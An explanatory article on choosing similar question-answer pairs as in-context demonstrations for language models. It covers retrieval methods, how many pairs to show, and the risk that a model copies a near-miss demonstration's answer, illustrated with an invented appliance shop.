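# Retrieving similar question-answer pairs as in-context demonstrations: effects on answer quality and the risk of copying

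## What retrieved demonstrations are

A large language model continues a text, called the prompt, one word or piece of a word at a time. When the prompt ends in a question, the model usually continues with an answer. When the prompt also contains a few earlier questions with their answers, the new answer tends to follow their pattern. Each of these question-answer pairs is called a demonstration, and the model's ability to adapt its output to them is called in-context learning.

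A system that uses retrieved demonstrations keeps a store of past question-answer pairs, the pool, and searches it whenever a new question arrives. It puts the pairs most similar to the new question into the prompt and leaves the rest out. (Some writers call this dynamic few-shot or kNN few-shot prompting, kNN being short for "k nearest neighbours".) Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models*, a survey of the field, write a demonstration as a pair $d_i = (q_i, a_i)$ and the prompt as

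$$q_1\,a_1\;\ldots\;q_k\,a_k\;q_*$$

where $q_*$ is the new question and $k$ the number of demonstrations. Retrieval decides which $k$ pairs stand in front of $q_*$. The model stays the same.

In-context learning is "learning" only in a loose sense, because the model's weights, the numbers set during training, do not change, and the effect ends with the reply. Parry, Ganguly and Chandra (2024) call the word a misnomer in *In-Context Learning*. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the OpenAI paper that introduced GPT-3 and popularised the term "in-context learning", left open whether a model learns a new task from its demonstrations or recognises one from its training.

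One of their tests suggests how much can come from format alone. LAMBADA is a benchmark in which the model must supply the last word of a passage, and GPT-3 had no way of knowing that the answer had to be a single word. With a set of fill-in-the-blank demonstrations its accuracy rose from 76.2% to 86.4%. The demonstrations came from other passages, so what they added was mostly the shape of an answer. (A single demonstration did worse than none, at 72.5%.)

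### One question, five prompts

Larkfield, an invented shop, sells kitchen appliances online. Its staff have answered 4,000 customer questions, and these question-answer pairs form the pool from which demonstrations are retrieved. A customer now asks, "I opened my K2 kettle last week. Can I still return it?" Larkfield accepts returns of opened appliances within 30 days of delivery, but not of opened water filters. The right answer is yes, up to 30 days after delivery.

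A **zero-shot** prompt contains an instruction and the customer's question, with no demonstrations. It doesn't include Larkfield's rules, so the model falls back on what shops commonly do. It might well reply that most shops accept returns within 14 days if the box is unopened, which is fluent but wrong for Larkfield.

**A fixed prompt written by hand.** Someone at the shop writes three pairs, and the same three stand above every question that comes in:

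> Answer the customer's question in one or two sentences.
>
> Question: Where is my order? Answer: You can follow it with the tracking link in your dispatch email.
>
> Question: Does the T1 toaster have a defrost setting? Answer: Yes. Press the snowflake button after you lower the bread.
>
> Question: Can I pay by bank transfer? Answer: Sorry, we only take cards.
>
> Question: I opened my K2 kettle last week. Can I still return it? Answer:

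The reply will now probably have the right length and tone, though the prompt still contains no rule about returns. The shop could add a pair about returns, but it cannot write a pair for each of 4,000 questions.

With **a fixed prompt drawn at random**, a script picks three pairs from the pool once and uses them for every customer. Nobody has to write the demonstrations, but answer quality can depend on which pairs are drawn. In *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), accuracy on one sentiment task ranged from 86.9% to 95.8% across five random draws.

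With **a fresh random draw**, the script picks three new pairs for each question. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 this way, typically with 10 to 100 demonstrations. Good and bad draws average out over many questions, so this is a steadier baseline than a single fixed draw, but it does little to help any particular customer. If 40 of Larkfield's 4,000 pairs concern the return of an opened appliance, three random picks will include at least one of them about 3% of the time.

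**A retrieved prompt.** The system converts the customer's question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text so that similar texts lie close together. It has already done the same for every question in the pool. It then takes the nearest neighbours, the pool questions whose embeddings lie closest:

> Answer the customer's question in one or two sentences.
>
> Question: How long do I have to send back a toaster I have used once? Answer: 30 days from delivery. We take opened appliances as long as every part is in the box.
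>
> Question: My K2 kettle is out of its box but I have changed my mind. Can I get a refund? Answer: Yes. You can return an opened kettle within 30 days of delivery.
>
> Question: I opened my K2 filter last week. Can I still return it? Answer: No. For hygiene reasons we cannot take back a filter once you have opened it.
>
> Question: I opened my K2 kettle last week. Can I still return it? Answer:

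Two of these pairs contain the rule that decides the kettle question. The filter pair is a near-miss, meaning a pool question that looks like the new one but has a different answer. It differs from the customer's question by one word, so an embedding would quite likely rank it above the pair about the unboxed kettle, which shares much less of the customer's wording.

In real systems, questions that score as highly similar often need different answers. Xin and Abouelseoud (2026), in *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, give the example of one customer who wants to pause a subscription and another who wants to cancel one. *Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources* (2026) reports the same problem with business data, where questions about different regions or time periods can exceed 0.95 in cosine similarity (1 means that two embeddings point in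 the same direction).

With the filter pair in its prompt, a model may apply the appliance rule and write "yes", or it may follow the closest match and write "no". Answer copying means giving a new question the answer from a similar demonstration, whether or not that answer fits. Parry and colleagues illustrate it with the film review "Too slow for a science fiction". When the only retrieved demonstration is "Ideally paced for a science fiction", labelled positive, the model labels the new review positive too. When they add a second positive review, which praises a fast-paced film, the model correctly changes its label to negative. This is a single case, and it is not obvious why another positive example should push the label the other way. Perhaps the two reviews together link praise to pace, while one alone offers little beyond the shared words "for a science fiction".

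### Documents, caches and fine-tuning

Three other techniques also draw on a store of text or of past answers, and people mix them up with this one.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches documents. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) split Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words and trained a model to answer each question with the most relevant chunks in its input. At Larkfield, the equivalent would be to fetch the returns policy. The answer should follow from that policy, whereas a past question-answer pair shows how an earlier question was answered and may concern another product.

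The difference is clearest when the new question contains its own facts. In *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2*, Nanyonga, Yilmaz and colleagues (2026) used a small model to extract hazards, causes and consequences from accident reports, and retrieved annotated reports of other accidents as demonstrations. Those demonstrations could illustrate how to label a hazard, but the report being analyzed was still the only source for what happened in that accident.

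In customer service, a retrieved pair can serve as both a precedent and evidence. The pair about the unboxed kettle shows how a similar question was answered, and it also contains the returns rule. When retrieved pairs improve answers in a setting like this, some of the gain may come from the facts in them rather than from their use as examples.

The label "RAG" doesn't show whether a system retrieves solved examples or outside knowledge, so anyone who sees it in a table of results has to check what kind of text the system fetched. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht, 2026) uses "RAG" for a method that fetches five similar solved examples and no outside knowledge. The paper's fixed prompt is unusually large, with 100 to 300 demonstrations, so its comparison is partly one of many examples against few.

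A semantic cache answers without the language model. It compares the new question with stored ones and, above some similarity threshold, returns the stored answer unchanged. This is fast and takes little compute, but at Larkfield it could send the kettle's owner the answer about filters. On two public benchmarks, Xin and Abouelseoud found that a loose threshold served a wrong answer on 11% to 34% of all requests. A blinded human check then showed that the benchmarks' correctness labels were noisy among very similar questions, so the true rates are lower. They attribute the errors to the threshold measuring whether two questions are alike rather than whether the old answer holds for the new one, which still seems right. *Conversational Query Engine* reports a worse result. In its test of 200 queries, 146 had no valid stored answer, and matching on similarity alone would have returned a stored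 answer to all 146.

A model that receives the filter pair as a demonstration can still use the word "kettle" in the question below it, whereas a cache returns the stored answer as soon as it finds a match. But if the model always repeated the answer from the closest demonstration, it would act like a cache while taking longer and using more electricity.

Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *ComRAG*, built a question-answering system for technical communities that moves between these methods according to similarity:

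- Above a high threshold, it returns the stored answer directly.
- In a middle band, it puts the similar pairs into the prompt and the model writes a new reply.
- Below that band, it fetches documents, along with past answers that scored badly, as examples of what to avoid.

Retrieved demonstrations in the sense used here are the middle band.

Fine-tuning on the pool adjusts the model's weights so that it becomes more likely to produce the stored answers, and afterwards the prompt needs no demonstrations. Brown and colleagues say this usually requires thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. If Larkfield changed its returns rule, it would have to train the model again, but with retrieved demonstrations it would only have to correct the affected pairs in the pool. Many users can't fine-tune because the model's owner doesn't give them access to the weights.

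The two approaches also generalise differently. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave a Gemini model the same invented facts either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. One dataset gave the names of fictional celebrities followed by descriptions, and the model was tested on producing the name from the description. The fine-tuned model scored near zero, while the model with the data in its prompt scored near the maximum. Their prompts held a whole dataset or a large part of one, so the result is evidence about in-context learning in general but little evidence about prompts with a handful of similar pairs. They also closed the gap on this test by having a model write out further inferences from the data and including those in the fine-tuning.

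Fine-tuning can be combined with in-context demonstrations by training a model on prompts that already contain them. *Contrast Matters* (2026) found that when the training demonstrations were always similar to the input, the model became more prone to copy labels from the prompt.

### Where the method came from

The idea of starting from a similar past case is older than in-context learning. According to *Generating Sentences by Editing Prototypes* (2017), image-captioning systems from 2013 and 2014 retrieved an existing caption and trimmed it to suit a new picture. The paper's own model edited a sentence from its training set into a new one, but had no question to match the sentence to.

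*A Retrieve-and-Edit Framework for Predicting Structured Outputs* (Hashimoto, Oren and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that retrieves a question along with its answer. To write code for "Sum the first two elements in tmp", the system might retrieve the code for "Sum the first 5 items in Customers", and a neural network trained as an editor would then change the parts that differ. On Python functions, the full system scored 34.7 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference text, while a similar network without retrieval scored 19.2. The retrieved code scored 29.9 without editing, so most of the gain on this measure was present before the editing step.

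*Retrieve and Refine* (Weston, Dinan and Miller, 2018) appended a retrieved reply to a dialogue model's input. The model sometimes ignored the reply, sometimes used part of it, and sometimes copied it. In the basic version, 8% of outputs shared more than 80% of their words with the retrieved reply. This share rose to 42% when the researchers cut part of the other input to give the retrieved reply more weight. Near-copies with a word or two changed were wrong more often than not. In one, the model replaced "peak" with "glacier" in a sentence about sneaking a look at a jazz concert. To avoid such errors, the researchers added a rule that sent the retrieved reply verbatim whenever the model's output overlapped with it by more than 60%.

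All of these systems had to be trained to use what they retrieved. GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, could use examples in its prompt without retraining, so it didn't need a trained editor. Liu and colleagues, who credit the retrieve-and-edit work, combined the two ideas in KATE, which gives GPT-3 a question's nearest neighbours as demonstrations. In a 2024 survey, Luo and colleagues compared 22 papers on the approach.

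Researchers have since asked whether the retrieved pair improves the answer, and whether the model reasons from the pair or repeats it. Accuracy alone can't show whether a model is reasoning. At Larkfield, a model that repeats the unboxed-kettle pair writes a correct "yes", but repeating the filter pair produces a confident "no".

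## How similar question-answer pairs are found

If a model sometimes repeats the answer of the closest demonstration, it matters a lot which pair the search ranks closest. The usual search compares only the questions, and the stored answers have no effect until the chosen pairs are in the prompt. At Larkfield, the search therefore ranks the filter pair and the unboxed-kettle pair only by how closely their questions resemble the customer's.

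### Nearest neighbours, step by step

Liu and colleagues described the standard procedure when they introduced KATE. It needs a pool, the number $k$ of demonstrations to show, and an encoder, which is a neural network that turns text into an embedding.

1. The system runs every pool question through the encoder once and stores the embeddings.
2. When a new question arrives, the system embeds it with the same encoder.
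3. It computes a similarity score between the new embedding and each stored one.
4. It keeps the $k$ pairs with the highest scores and puts them, questions and answers together, in front of the new question.

Larkfield would do step 1 once, and again only for pairs that staff add or correct. Each customer then waits for one embedding and 4,000 comparisons, which take a few milliseconds at most. Searching millions of pairs quickly requires special software, such as the FAISS library.

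Liu and colleagues use two similarity scores. Write $v_*$ for the embedding of the new question and $v_i$ for that of pool question $i$. The Euclidean score is the straight-line distance between the two, with a minus sign so that a short distance gives a high score:

$$s_i = -\lVert v_* - v_i \rVert = -\sqrt{\sum_j (v_{*j} - v_{ij})^2}$$

The cosine score measures the angle between them and ignores how long they are:

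$$s_i = \frac{v_* \cdot v_i}{\lVert v_* \rVert \, \lVert v_i \rVert}$$

The top of the fraction is the dot product, found by multiplying the vectors number by number and adding the results. $\lVert v \rVert$ is the length of a vector $v$, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers.

Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the encoder turns the kettle question into (2, 1, 2) and four of the pool questions into the invented vectors below.

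| Pool question | Embedding | Cosine | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending back a used toaster | (4, 1, 3) | 0.98 | 2.24 |
| Returning an opened K2 filter | (2, 2, 2) | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Refund on an unboxed K2 kettle | (1, 0, 2) | 0.89 | 1.41 |
| Where is my order? | (0, 3, 0) | 0.33 | 3.46 |

For the filter question, the dot product is 2×2 + 1×2 + 2×2 = 10. The two vectors have lengths 3 and 3.46, so the cosine is 10 / (3 × 3.46) = 0.96. They differ only in the middle number, by 1, so the distance is 1.

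With $k = 2$, both scores select the filter, but the cosine score also selects the toaster, while the Euclidean score selects the unboxed kettle. The toaster's vector points in almost the same direction as the new question's but is longer, which worsens only its Euclidean score. If the system first scales every embedding to length 1, both scores give the same order, because the squared distance between two such vectors is exactly 2 minus twice their cosine.

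The encoder matters as well as the formula. Liu and colleagues compared several and got different accuracies from the same pool.

### Matching words

BM25 is an older search-engine method that needs no neural network. It scores each stored text by the words the text shares with the query. A shared word counts for more if it is rare in the pool, and each repetition adds less than the one before. BM25 also lowers the scores of long texts because they are more likely to match words by chance.

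A common measure of a word's rarity is the logarithm of the ratio of the pool size to the number of texts that contain the word. If 60 of Larkfield's 4,000 questions contain "K2" and 1,500 contain "my", the weights are about 4.2 and 1.0, so a match on "K2" counts roughly four times as much.

The kettle question has eleven different words. It shares ten of them with the filter question, five with the question about the unboxed kettle, and only the word "I" with "How long do I have to send back a toaster I have used once?" BM25 would therefore rank the toaster pair very low, although its answer states the returns rule. An encoder might rank it higher, because it might place "send back" near "return".

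In published comparisons, BM25 does better than this example suggests. Rubin, Herzig and Berant (2021), in *Learning To Retrieve Prompts for In-Context Learning*, tested three tasks in which a model rewrites a sentence in a formal notation, such as turning "call Zoey's wife" into a phone command. With demonstrations chosen by BM25, GPT-Neo, which has 2.7 billion weights, got 26.0%, 52.9% and 46.1% of answers correct. With demonstrations chosen by sentence embeddings, it got 21.6%, 48.7% and 43.6%, and with random ones it never reached 9%. Perhaps exact words matter more in such tasks because the output often repeats words from the input.

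BM25 and embedding search performed about equally in *Learning to Retrieve In-Context Examples for Large Language Models* (Wang, Yang and Wei, 2023). Averaged over 30 varied tasks, BM25 scored 61.3 and two off-the-shelf embedding models scored 61.4 and 62.1. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of how to detect illicit promotion, reports that both kinds of search beat random selection at almost every number of demonstrations, and that the differences shrink from about 32 demonstrations onwards.

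Embeddings clearly outperform BM25 on some tasks. One is MNLI, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. In *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning*, Kweon, Kang and colleagues (2025) report that a Llama model with 8 billion weights scored 66.3% on MNLI when its demonstrations were nearest neighbours by embedding, and 50.8% when BM25 chose them.

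### Similar questions are not always useful ones

In one of Rubin and colleagues' tasks, the model has to break a question into steps. For the test question "Give the code of the airport with the least flights", a retriever trained to find pairs with overlapping outputs returned "What destination has the fewest number of flights?" as its top result. This matches the test question's topic and comparison but doesn't ask for a code, and the model got the answer wrong.

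Rubin and colleagues' retriever returned "What is the code of the city with the most students?" This question is not about airports, but its steps are to list the cities, find the students in each, count them, take the city with the highest count and return its code. The airport question needs the same five steps with "lowest" in place of "highest", and this time the model answered correctly.

A mathematical problem can stay the same when it is completely reworded, but a small change in notation can make it a different problem. *MathNet* (Wen, Zainal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of $x^2 + y^2 = 1$, which is equivalent to $\sqrt{a^2 + b^2} = 1$ but not to $x + y = 1$. Search systems often rank $x + y = 1$ as the closer match because it looks more like the original.

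The researchers built a benchmark, MathNet-Retrieve, to measure how often this happens. A language model wrote equivalent versions of mathematical Olympiad problems at three levels of difficulty, along with near-misses that need a different method. Two language models then checked the pairs, and the researchers kept only those on which both agreed.

One of the original problems asks for every positive integer $n$ such that, for each divisor $d$ of $n$, either $d+1$ is prime or $d+1$ divides $n$. The easy version renames the variables and swaps the two conditions. In the hard version, a theatre manager arranges $n$ seats in rows. The near-miss keeps the original wording but uses numbers $d$ whose square divides $n+1$, and replaces one $d+1$ with $d-1$.

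The test takes 15,000 problems as queries and searches a corpus of 117,088 problems, made up of originals and their variants, by cosine similarity. A search succeeds if the equivalent version comes first or, on a looser measure, within the top ten. These are the success rates, in per cent, for the two strongest embedding models:

| Embedding model | First, easy | First, medium | First, hard | First, average | Top ten, average |
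|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| qwen3-embedding-4B | 14.76 | 2.91 | 0.01 | 5.89 | 72.07 |
| gemini-embedding-001 | 11.36 | 2.46 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 80.74 |

The equivalent problem ranked first only about 5% of the time, though the Gemini model placed it in the top ten about 81% of the time. For the hard versions, the Gemini model placed it in the top ten 54% of the time.

The scoring probably understates how well the search works. All three levels share one corpus, and only the version from the level under test counts as correct. If a search for the theatre version returns the version with renamed variables, it apparently counts as a miss, although that problem would make an excellent demonstration. Only one problem can rank first, so if the same queries ran at each level, the three first-place rates can be added together for a rough correction, which gives about 18% for the Qwen model and 14% for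 the Gemini model. Even with this correction, the top result was not an equivalent problem in more than 80% of searches.

A system that shows only the single nearest neighbour would usually show the wrong problem here. One that shows ten would usually include the right problem, but probably with several near-misses beside it, and the answer would depend on which of them the model followed. Most pools contain fewer deliberate traps than this corpus. (A demonstration also need not be equivalent to be useful, and Wen and colleagues ran a separate test of whether related problems help models solve new ones.)

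### Training the search on the model's answers

A system can try to measure directly how useful a question-answer pair is, since resemblance may be a poor guide to usefulness. Rubin and colleagues did this with a retriever called Efficient Prompt Retriever (EPR), which they trained on the pool, where the correct answers are available.

For each pool question $q$ with right answer $a$, BM25 first finds 50 other pairs whose answers resemble $a$. A language model then scores each candidate pair $d$ by the probability it gives to the right answer when $d$ is the only demonstration:

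$$s(d) = P(a \mid d, q)$$

The five candidates with the highest scores become positive examples and the five with the lowest become negative ones. Two encoders, one for questions and one for whole pairs, then learn to place $q$ near its positives and away from its negatives. For a positive example $d^+$ and negatives $d^-_j$, training minimises

$$L = -\log \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(q, d^+))}{\exp(\text{sim}(q, d^+)) + \sum_j \exp(\text{sim}(q, d^-_j))}$$

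where sim is the dot product of the two embeddings. The loss is small when the positive pair scores far above all the negatives. After training, the search runs like ordinary nearest-neighbour search, with the new encoders and with each stored answer now included in its pair's embedding.

EPR raised GPT-Neo's scores on the three tasks to 31.9%, 64.2% and 54.3%, 6 to 11 points above BM25. The same retriever, trained on the small model's probabilities, also helped the much larger GPT-3, which scored 62.6% on the phone-command task with EPR and 52.5% with BM25.

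EPR still had a lot of room for improvement, because it often ranked another pair above a useful one. In a test on the question-breaking task with a single demonstration, EPR's choice led to the right answer for 23.0% of the questions, while at least one of BM25's 50 candidates would have done so for 53.6%. The researchers found those candidates by searching with the right answer, which a working system could not do.

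The training signal $s(d)$ is high whether a pair raises the probability of the right answer by showing how to work it out or simply by containing the same answer, which the language model can copy. Wang and colleagues, who trained their own retriever on this kind of signal, report that its top results tend to share the test question's wording pattern or its label. A retriever that reliably finds pairs with the right label has in effect answered the question, and the language model only has to repeat the answer.

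The retriever LLM-R covers 30 tasks and a pool of about 6.3 million question-answer pairs. BM25 retrieves candidate pairs, and LLaMA-7B ranks them by the probability it assigns to the right answer when each candidate is in the prompt. A reward model then learns to reproduce this ranking. It takes the question, its right answer and the candidate pair together, so it can compare them in detail, but it can't be used on new questions because their answers are unknown. A fast embedding model is therefore trained to reproduce the reward model's scores. The embedding model can then retrieve new candidates for another round.

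With eight demonstrations, the average score over the 30 tasks was 57.9 for random selection, 61.3 for BM25, 63.5 for a reimplementation of EPR, and 66.5 for LLM-R after two rounds. A third round did not improve LLM-R's score.

Much of the gain came from a few kinds of task. The score rose from 54.7 with BM25 to 72.5 on tasks where the model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On factual questions with no source text, LLM-R scored 48.7, slightly below an off-the-shelf embedding model's 49.0. Wang and colleagues expected little gain on these questions because they depend mainly on what the model learned in training. Their retriever's advantage over BM25 also shrank to 0.4 points with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the strongest model they tested. This is a single result on a model that is now old, but it is a reason for caution about trained retrievers whose gains have been shown only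 with small models.

Another option is to filter the search results with a second model. Song, Li and Xu (2026), in *Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?*, take the 20 nearest neighbours and ask the second model whether each labelled example would be useful for classifying the new question. They use versions of Jev, a type of model that gives probabilities for such decisions, and keep the pairs it rates most likely to be useful. On five text-classification datasets with eight demonstrations, this beat plain nearest neighbours by 3.3 to 6.3 points on average. The two models answering the questions were very small, with 1 and 1.7 billion weights.

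The check replaced many of the original neighbours, but when Song and colleagues tried the demonstrations one at a time on the smaller model, the new ones were less useful than the discarded ones on two of the five datasets. Twenty extra model runs per question also take a lot of compute, so Song and colleagues trained a small network to approximate the scores.

*Easier to Judge than to Find* (2026) describes a method that selects demonstrations by predicted success instead of ranking them by similarity. The researchers run the model on training questions with many random sets of demonstrations, record which sets lead to right answers, and train small judges to predict success. For a new question, the system draws random sets until a judge accepts one. If it runs out of tries, it uses a random set.

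### Choosing a set of pairs

EPR and LLM-R score each pair separately, as plain nearest-neighbour search does, so the eight best pairs may be nearly identical. Wang and colleagues saw this problem on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset in which many questions share a passage. LLM-R often retrieved examples with little variety and scored lower than random selection.

The simplest remedy is to reward variety. A determinantal point process, for instance, scores a whole set of question-answer pairs together and gives higher scores to sets whose members are relevant but have embeddings that point in different directions. In Kweon and colleagues' tests on six datasets with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this scored 0.2 to 1.1 points higher than nearest-neighbour selection. Variety may also reduce the harm from stored answers that are wrong.

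Kweon and colleagues' own method, TopicK, tries to cover the topics a question needs. It prepares the pool in advance. A topic-mining tool builds a list of topics, and GPT-4o marks the main ones for each pair. A small network then learns to predict topics from an embedding, so that a new question needs no language-model call before its demonstrations are chosen. The system also measures how often the answering model gets pool questions on each topic right in a zero-shot prompt. For a new question $q_*$ and a candidate pair $d$, the score is

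$$r(q_*, d) = \sum_t \frac{R_t \, C_t}{K_t}$$

where, for each topic $t$, $R_t$ is how much the question requires it, $C_t$ is how much the pair covers it, and $K_t$ is the model's zero-shot accuracy on it. Topics on which the model is weak therefore count for more. TopicK adds a weighted cosine score and picks the best pair. It then recalculates $C_t$ for the remaining pairs so that only topics not yet covered earn credit, and repeats this until it has enough demonstrations.

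One example is a multiple-choice question about what to call organisms that eat mainly plants, with the answer "herbivore". All the methods compared on this question first pick a demonstration about carnivores. One method, which picks the pairs that most reduce the model's uncertainty, then adds another about carnivores. For TopicK, the ratio of $R_t$ to $K_t$ is 1.16 for the topic "herbivore" (0.87 to 0.75) and 1.06 for "omnivore" (0.90 to 0.85). TopicK then adds a question about what herbivores eat, whose answer is "plants".

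After that, the right answer became much more likely, which isn't surprising because the prompt now contained the fact needed to answer the question, stated in reverse. In cases like this, some of what coverage adds is information, which helps the person asking but tells us little about whether the model learned a method from the examples.

TopicK beat plain nearest neighbours by 1.3 to 3.4 points on the 8-billion-parameter model, depending on the dataset. It also helped commercial models. With five demonstrations, GPT-4o mini's score rose from 82.5% to 86.5% on QNLI, a test of whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

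### Matching the steps of the solution

For problems that take several steps, the closest match may be a problem with the same sequence of steps, even if the topic is different. *SALA* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) searches for such sequences directly.

The method starts with 13 general operations from earlier work, such as selecting a set, merging two sets or doing arithmetic. A language model reads the training questions and proposes new operations where those 13 are not enough. In one problem, a man spends $10 on lunch and then a quarter of his remaining money on a $5 ice cream, and the question is how much he had at first. For this problem, the model proposed "define", which introduces an unknown, and "algebra", which solves for it. The system removes duplicates, then uses a language model to write each pool question, and later each new question, as a sequence of operations. The ice-cream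 problem becomes define, arithmetic, arithmetic, algebra.

To compare two sequences, SALA embeds a description of each operation and lines the sequences up with dynamic time warping, a technique from speech recognition that can match one step to several. Let $d_{i,j}$ be the distance between operation $i$ of the new question and operation $j$ of the candidate. The lowest total cost of lining them up to that point, $T_{i,j}$, is this distance plus the cheapest of the three ways of getting there:

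$$T_{i,j} = d_{i,j} + \min(T_{i-1,j-1},\; T_{i-1,j},\; T_{i,j-1})$$

The system divides the final cost by the number of matched steps, caps the result at 1, adds 1, and takes the reciprocal. Scores range from 0.5 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match. A candidate with the sequence define, arithmetic, algebra scores 1 because its one arithmetic step can match both arithmetic steps in the ice-cream problem at no cost. An exact comparison from the start would find a mismatch at the third step. The match is also rather coarse, because addition, subtraction, multiplication and division all count as "arithmetic".

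The new operations can change which demonstration the system finds. Without a "modulo" operation, the sequence for a question about a remainder had nine steps, including division, multiplication and subtraction, and best matched a problem about proportions. Adding the operation shortened the sequence to seven steps, and the best match became another remainder problem.

Ji and colleagues tested SALA on two sets of mathematical word problems and two sets of commonsense questions. The table gives average accuracy across the four sets, as a percentage.

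| Model | Random | BM25 | Nearest neighbours | Nearest neighbours with variety | SALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 80.37 | 79.54 | 80.34 | 79.39 | 82.76 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.78 | 82.28 | 82.69 | 82.14 | 85.23 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 87.39 | 88.70 | 89.78 | 89.18 | 91.42 |

Choosing by similar wording was no better than choosing at random on the Llama model. Adding variety, again with a determinantal point process, made the results slightly worse on all three models, though Kweon and colleagues found the opposite on other datasets. SALA had the best average each time, 1.6 to 2.5 points above nearest neighbours.

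That margin might be smaller if the nearest-neighbour baseline used a current embedding model instead of BERT, a 2018 encoder not trained to compare sentences. SALA also needs a language model to write out the steps of every new question before the search can start.

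## How the pairs are placed in the prompt

After a search returns a ranked list of pairs, someone still has to decide how many to show, in what order, and how much of each stored answer to include. These decisions can affect accuracy as much as the search method does, and they also affect how much compute each question takes.

### How many pairs

*The Few-shot Dilemma* (Tang, Tuncel and colleagues, 2025) found that adding demonstrations to a prompt can lower accuracy, whereas earlier studies mostly found that accuracy rises or levels off. The researchers had seven models sort software requirements into functional ones (what a program must do) and non-functional ones (qualities such as speed or security). They gave the models up to 160 demonstrations, chosen at random, by embedding, or by TF-IDF, a word-matching score related to BM25. TF-IDF worked best for nearly every model.

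On the larger of Tang and colleagues' two datasets, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B did best with about 5 to 20 demonstrations and then slowly got worse, which they call over-prompting. DeepSeek-V3 levelled off, while Mistral-7B kept improving. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, got worse from the start. On the smaller dataset, with more than 20 demonstrations, it either labelled everything functional or guessed.

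The decline may occur because a long prompt is harder for a model to use, or because each added neighbour is less similar to the question than the one before. Adding neighbours changes both prompt length and similarity, so these curves can't separate the two effects. Pairs may also interfere with each other. Parry and colleagues point out that two pairs that each lead to the right answer alone may lead to a wrong one together.

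The best number of demonstrations also depends heavily on the model. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) asked five models to sort 200 news articles into four categories, with the same balanced demonstrations for every article. The table gives F1 scores out of 100. F1 combines how often a label is right when the model uses it with the share of articles in that category that the model labels correctly.

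| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 88.6 | 89.6 | 92.2 | 91.7 | 89.8 | 91.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.5 | 82.5 | 87.5 | 87.1 | 89.1 | 89.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.5 | 86.5 | 86.6 | 84.2 | 83.5 | 55.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87.7 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 70.4 | 74.6 | 69.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.7 | 75.7 | 63.5 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 78.1 |

With 200 articles, differences of three or four points could easily be chance, so the two top rows are nearly flat. The Llama rows are not. Two of these models did best with no demonstrations, and the third needed one but collapsed at eight. (A prompt with fewer than four demonstrations can't show all four categories, which may explain some of the losses.)

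The best number of demonstrations varies similarly on other tasks. *Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning* (2025) reports that the gains of two Gemini 2.0 models on algebra levelled off at about 10 demonstrations and mostly turned into losses beyond 50. In *Delta-KNN* (2025), a study of Alzheimer's detection, four well-chosen demonstrations beat 20, 50 or 80 chosen by standard methods. *AdapShot* (Ou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 1,024 demonstrations. On QNLI, a test of whether a sentence answers a question, Qwen2.5-7B scored 54% with 8 demonstrations, 78% with 256 and 67% with 1,024.

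### A different number for each question

Parry and colleagues compare the choice of $k$ to deciding how far down a list of search results to read. A question probably needs only a few pairs if its neighbours all have the same answer, and may need more if they disagree. *One size doesn't fit all* (Chandra, Ganguly and Ounis, 2024) presents a method that is based on this idea and can also show no pairs.

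1. For each question in a sample of the pool, they ran the language model 11 times, with 0 to 10 nearest neighbours in the prompt, and recorded which runs gave the right answer.
2. They trained a small network to predict those 11 results from the question's embedding and its neighbours' labels.
3. For a new question, the system shows the number of neighbours in which the network has most confidence.

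Across four classification tasks and three fairly small models, the adaptive method raised F1 by 1 to 11 points over the best fixed number of demonstrations, which was chosen on held-out data. The largest gain was on TREC, where the model sorts questions by the kind of answer they need. On that task, the F1 of Phi-2, which has 2.7 billion weights, rose from 61.9 to 72.9, while the average number of demonstrations fell from 8 to 5.6.

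Chandra and colleagues also estimated the score Phi-2 would reach on TREC with the best number of demonstrations for each question, and got 93.1 with an average of only 1.3 demonstrations. This ceiling is probably too high because a question counts as correct if any of 11 runs gets it right, so a model that switches between answers gets credit for lucky guesses.

Ou and colleagues avoid training a predictor. They rank the demonstrations by relevance and add them in steps, and after each step they ask the model whether it is confident enough to answer. From its probabilities for "Yes" and "No" they compute the entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

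$$H = -\,p(\text{Yes})\log p(\text{Yes}) - p(\text{No})\log p(\text{No})$$

The system stops adding demonstrations once $H$ falls below a threshold. As written, this rule would also stop the search when the model confidently predicts that it cannot answer, because a confident "No" gives the same low entropy as a confident "Yes".

With Qwen2.5-7B, the method still beat every fixed number of demonstrations tested on all seven datasets, including GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, where it scored 64.9% against 58.1%. With Llama-3.2-3B, it won on one of three datasets. Some of the baselines are suspiciously weak. Qwen2.5-7B scored 13.6% on simple arithmetic word problems with no demonstrations, and since scoring required an exact match, part of its gain from demonstrations probably came from seeing the expected answer format.

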